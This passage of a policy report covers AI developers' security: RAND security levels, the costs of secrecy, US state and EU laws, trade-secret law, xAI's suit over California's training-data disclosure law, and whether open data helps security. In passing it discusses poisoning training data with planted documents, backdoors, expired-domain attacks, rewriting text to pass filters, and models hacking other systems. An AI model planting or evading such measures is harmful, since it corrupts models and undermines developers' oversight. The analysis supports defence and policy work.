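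That is starting to change. For a July 2026 workshop, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, scheduled talks on the SL5 Standard, a RAND standard for level 3, and a framework from the government's AI centre. NIST also drafted guidance on AI data-centre security and took comments until September 25, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, from the law firm Wiley. Until auditors apply a common standard, a developer's claim to have reached level 3 is mostly a self-assessment.

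### The cost to research

Researchers make progress partly by combining ideas from different teams, and compartments are meant to keep those ideas apart. At the higher levels, Dr Chen gets an answer to her question but never sees the recipe, so she cannot notice mistakes in it or suggest improvements. The experts who advised RAND did not really dispute this drawback, but they disagreed about whether the extra security justified it.

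The case for strict secrecy is strongest for methods that competitors are unlikely to rediscover soon. As a rough illustration, suppose strict security slows research by a tenth, so that each year the developer falls a little over a month further behind where it would have been. If the measures prevent a theft that would have given a rival a six-month advantage, the benefit outweighs the delay for about five years. If the rival would have found the same method within weeks, the delay outweighs the benefit much sooner.

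A company can protect some secrets more strictly than others. It could keep its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2, or put a few unusual techniques in strict compartments and leave the rest open to all its researchers. The SL5 Standard makes a similar compromise. It allows quick experiments outside the enclaves but confines untested code to machines with few privileges. Such compromises reduce the burden of security, but somebody has to decide early which ideas are valuable, and a technique's importance may only become clear after many employees have heard about it.

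Experts also disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielding against stray signals. Several from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most from intelligence agencies considered them essential against states. The cybersecurity specialists may rarely have encountered such attacks, and the intelligence veterans may judge every target by the standards of a spy agency. Public evidence can't settle the question, because a successful attack of this kind would probably remain secret.

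### The cost to outside scrutiny

Secrecy hides a developer's mistakes as well as its methods, because outsiders cannot check a private corpus for poisoned data or leaked test answers. At level 4, the company reviews papers, blog posts and social media posts before staff publish them, and it could use that review to hold back an embarrassing safety result. Dividing a project into compartments also leaves fewer employees who understand enough of it to recognise a danger and warn others.

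Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly address this by including whistleblower protection from level 2 onward. They describe it as covering staff who report security problems, including abuse by insiders, but do not mention concerns about what a model might do. They also take no position on which methods developers should publish. A company could keep its recipe secret and still publish safety research, or let outside inspectors examine its data on site. The SL5 Standard allows escorted visitors into protected areas, so a company could combine strict security with inspection if it agreed to both. The inspectors could not publish everything they saw, so the public would have to trust their judgement.

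### The burden on staff

Few researchers would choose to live next to a data centre, report their relationships to an employer and ask permission to travel. At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest limiting some secrets to people with clearance from a single country, which would exclude even trustworthy foreign colleagues. A developer that imposed such rules widely might lose the people whose knowledge it was trying to protect, and they would take that knowledge with them. Heavy surveillance could also make employees resentful, and resentful employees are one of the threats that level 3 is meant to stop.

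The usual approach is to apply the strictest rules to very few people. In the SL5 Standard, only the top tier may enter protected areas without an escort, and the lowest tier is bound by little more than an ordinary confidentiality agreement. This works well for weights, which only a small group needs to access directly, but less well for methods, because the people who invent and use them make up much of the research staff.

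### Can any company stop a determined state?

States have stolen secrets from organisations with much better security than a technology company. RAND's examples include serious breaches of American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme, and several national security experts told its researchers that most attacks by the best-equipped states never become public. A private company also lacks some of the tools governments have. It cannot check job applicants against intelligence files, and Thiergart and colleagues note that only the American government and its contractors can get the country's strongest network encryption devices. They doubt that private vetting is enough for level 5 and leave open whether the state would have to take part.

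Security can still be worthwhile if it doesn't stop every attack. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 class 4 operations a year but only a handful of class 5 operations. To steal from a developer at level 4, a state would have to use one of its few class 5 operations, and most companies' training code would not be worth it. This argument is weaker for the developers that matter most. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard mainly for a company close to automating AI research, and a rival state might well make such a company its top target.

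IFP, an American think tank, therefore wants the White House to lead a two-to-three-year effort to make level 5 possible, with help from the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others. Government help would fill some of the gaps in vetting and equipment. It would also give officials more influence over a developer's staff and buildings, and perhaps more knowledge of its secrets. RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state, and it warns that security is much harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services have a record of operating against domestic targets.

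## What must developers protect by law, and what must they disclose?

RAND's security levels are only recommendations, but the European Union and three American states now have laws that require the largest developers to secure their models, though the state laws mention only weights. Other laws make developers publish information about their training data that some of them would rather keep secret.

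### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its security duty applies to companies that train such models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they manage the risk that their models contribute to a catastrophe. *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025), the law's text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, lists ten topics the framework must cover, including how the company protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer.

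That wording covers the integrity and confidentiality of weights, but it does not mention training data or code. SB 53 does not require a company to include them in its framework, though a company that does would then have to do what the framework says. The law also sets no minimum level of security. It is unclear whether poisoning counts as "modification", since someone who plants a document in the training data changes the weights without accessing them.

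New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment (New York State Assembly, 2026) repeats California's wording on weights. It also requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), uses the same wording on weights, but companies there do not need a framework until January 1, 2028.

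Most developers fall below the thresholds. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model on 5.5 trillion tokens took about

C ≈ 6 × N × D = 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴

operations, about a hundredth of the American threshold. The security duty also does not apply to a data supplier such as Mercor or to the maintainers of a software package, because they do not train frontier models. Yet intruders have used both routes to reach AI companies.

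All three states require developers to report a "critical safety incident", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the theft of data or code is not on the list of incidents. A company whose entire training pipeline was stolen would have nothing to report under these laws unless one of the listed harms followed, and Google would not have had to report Linwei Ding's copying of its files.

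### The European rule

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the provider's revenue. Olmo 3 still falls below the EU threshold, because its training took only about a tenth as many operations.

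The duty itself does not list training data or code, but one of the Act's recitals suggests "securing model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". Recitals help courts interpret the law but impose no duties. None of the three state laws has a comparable passage. A developer that protected its weights but left its training code exposed would therefore find it easier to comply with SB 53 than to show that its security was adequate in Europe.

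A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet the duty. Companies that sign it specify which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and criminals, and choose protections to match. Most of the detailed measures concern unreleased weights, which the code calls parameters. Signatories must report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

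### Penalties and audits

California can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. OpenAI spent about $1 million every 15 minutes in 2025, so the fines alone are unlikely to change how such a company behaves, although a public lawsuit by a state attorney general might.

The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to demand documents and evaluate models. It can do so when it sees a reason to, but the AI Act does not require regular security audits.

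Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports. New York's legislators considered requiring them, but the final law left them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Illinois will require developers to be audited every year from 2028. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted framework and everything else reasonably necessary for the work. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read the material on site and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

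This arrangement lets an outsider check a company's security without making the details public. But the auditor's main task is to judge whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. A company whose framework covers only weights could pass even if every employee kept a copy of its training code on a laptop. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, and a good auditor might notice the laptops, but the law does not require the company to secure them.

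### The White House commitments

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented it as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

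Duball reports that the agreement also calls for outside assessments and for an independent board-level committee to review progress reports on a company's controls. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The commitments mostly cover what models do. For example, companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and stop them from hacking other systems. The January standards could also cover who may copy a dataset or change training code, since the same access controls help protect against both people and AI agents. If the standards don't cover this, the agreement will add little to the protection of data and code.

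The value of the audits will also depend on who does them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the deal's approach to this a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assessments, so it would benefit from strict rules on who may do the work. But her question is reasonable, because an auditor has a reason to be lenient if the developer being audited chooses and pays it.

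| Rule | Who must comply | What the rule protects | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The model and its physical infrastructure; a recital also mentions algorithms and datasets | The Commission can investigate |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Unreleased weights | No required audit |
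| New York RAISE Act | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Unreleased weights | No required audit, but a state office reviews incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same thresholds as California | Unreleased weights | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| White House commitments | The six companies that signed | Depends on the standards due in January 2027 | Outside auditors, with no penalties |

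### Trade-secret law

Trade-secret law protects what the state AI laws leave out. Under the American federal statute, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because other people don't know it and can't easily find it out by proper means, and if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The EU's trade-secrets directive has a similar test. Filters, mixing recipes, grading code, expert-written examples and notes on failed experiments can all qualify.

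The reasonable measures that trade secret law requires do not have to be perfect. The jury that convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets had to find that Google had taken such measures, even though they had not stopped him. Confidentiality agreements, access limits and file logs help an owner show that its measures were reasonable. The law might not protect a training recipe that a developer posted where every employee and contractor could read it, with no warning that it was secret. Companies therefore have a legal reason to guard their data and code even where no regulator inspects them.

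An owner who wins can get a court order against further use of the secret, and compensation for its own losses or the thief's gains. If the theft was wilful and malicious, an American federal court can add up to twice that amount. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, as they did against Ding.

All this requires a defendant whom a court can reach, and a court may never reach an anonymous seller on a cybercrime forum. If TeamPCP published Mistral's files, as it threatened to, and they contained trade secrets, Mistral could still sue the thieves, but it would have great difficulty stopping other people from using methods they learned from a public copy.

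The law also allows independent discovery and reverse engineering. A rival that works out a secret method by itself, as several did after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, is not liable to the first inventor. How these rules apply to distillation is less clear. Asking a model questions and studying its answers looks like reverse engineering, but the developer can argue that using fake accounts and breaking the terms of service are improper means.

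Trade-secret law does little against poisoning, because someone who only adds or changes data has not taken a secret. Laws against hacking apply if the attacker broke into the developer's systems, but posting a misleading comment on a public web page in the hope that a crawler will collect it does not involve a break-in.

### What developers must publish about their data

The EU requires every provider of general-purpose models, including open-source models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. Under the Commission's template, providers name the large public datasets they used and, for text they scraped from the web, list the domains that supplied the most content, generally the top 10%. The template does not require them to publish the text or the filters.

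California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to generative AI systems that the public in California can use. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training datasets, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. The summary covers where the data came from, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). Developers must also state whether they bought or licensed any of the data. Unlike SB 53, the law has no revenue threshold, so it also applies to small developers.

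### xAI's challenge

Elon Musk's xAI sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025, to stop him from enforcing AB 2013. It argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In a later motion, xAI added that the law shows competitors how companies like it train their models, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The bill's author, Jacqui Irwin, had said that the disclosures would help consumers compare competing systems.

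The trade-secret argument rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. A trade secret can count as property, and forced publication destroys it. xAI also argued that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, and that it is too vague to satisfy the Fourteenth.

On March 5, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had standing to sue because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But xAI also had to show that the information it would have to disclose qualified as trade secrets, and he found its argument too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. He held only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* explains. He did not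 decide whether the law is constitutional.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. On July 22, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supported California on behalf of that group and a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from an advocacy group that also supports the law, expected a ruling later in the year. Developers have to comply in the meantime.

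The strength of xAI's objection depends on how specific a summary has to be. A competitor learns almost nothing from a statement that a company used public web pages, some of them copyrighted, but would learn much more from a list of every dataset the company had bought, with the size of each. Outsiders who want to check the data would also learn more from the list, so a summary vague enough to weaken xAI's objection is likely to be less useful to them. Hattingh notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have already published their summaries. This suggests that they thought they could comply without giving away anything important, although xAI's data might be more distinctive than theirs.

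*Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) discusses the case as one of several current overlaps between trade-secret law and AI. A win for xAI could make similar disclosure laws in other states harder to defend. It would not affect the EU's rule, which already requires regulators to take trade secrets into account.

### Does openness help or harm security?

How much a developer publishes affects both what outsiders can check and what an attacker can learn.

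| What the developer publishes | What outsiders can check | What attackers and rivals can learn |
|---|---|---|
| A general summary, as under AB 2013 | Whether the developer reports using copyrighted, personal or synthetic data | The kinds of sources it uses |
| Named datasets and leading web domains, as in the EU | Whether a known dataset or large site is among the sources | Which sites to target, and which sources the developer values |
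| The text, filters and training code, as with Olmo 3 | Whether a particular passage is in the data, and how the filters treat it | How to test planted text in advance, and the whole recipe |

Outsiders can search for planted text only if a developer publishes its full training data. A researcher can't find 250 poisoned documents in a summary, even an accurate one. Summaries are more useful to a publisher who suspects that a developer copied its site, or to someone who wants to know whether a model learned mostly from English. Without disclosure rules, this information may become public only by chance, as it reportedly did when a hacker obtained Suno's code.

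There is good evidence that open data helps people find problems. Graf and colleagues relied on public data to estimate planted comments, and Waight and colleagues relied on it to search for Chinese state media. Carlini and colleagues' work on expired domains led several maintainers to publish hashes. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse images in another public dataset, LAION-5B. Its maintainers took it offline and later released a cleaned version.

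There is less evidence that disclosure causes harm. Publishing a list of web addresses made the expired-domain attack possible, because the attacker has to know which domains to buy, but Carlini and colleagues found no convincing case of anyone using it. Public filters could also help an attacker, who can rewrite a text until it passes, though this barely worked in Graf and colleagues' test. Secrecy might matter more for a filter designed to catch poisoned data, since an attacker could study it to learn what to avoid.

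Secrecy also does little to stop an attacker who needs no inside information. It is widely known that most developers use Common Crawl and Wikipedia. Hu and colleagues' backdoor did not depend on knowing the model's design, and the Pravda network got its pages into Common Crawl without any secret information.

Fully open developers are an imperfect test of how openness would affect a company like OpenAI. Far fewer people use Olmo 3 than ChatGPT, so attackers have less reason to target it, which may be why no attacks are known. Outsiders also cannot search a closed developer's data to compare it with Olmo 3's. Its developer, Ai2, is a non-profit that wants others to copy its methods. A company that spends billions on research would lose much of its lead if it published the same material, even if nobody poisoned its data.

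Developers could give outsiders some of the benefits of openness without publishing everything. An inspector could search a private corpus on the developer's premises, under confidentiality rules like those Illinois allows for its audits. A certificate like Liu and Sharma's could show whether a particular text was in the training data without revealing the rest. But SB 315 gives auditors access only to what they need to check compliance, and none of the three state laws requires developers to keep poisoned documents out of their training data. An auditor in Illinois who wanted to search a corpus for planted documents might therefore have no right to see it.
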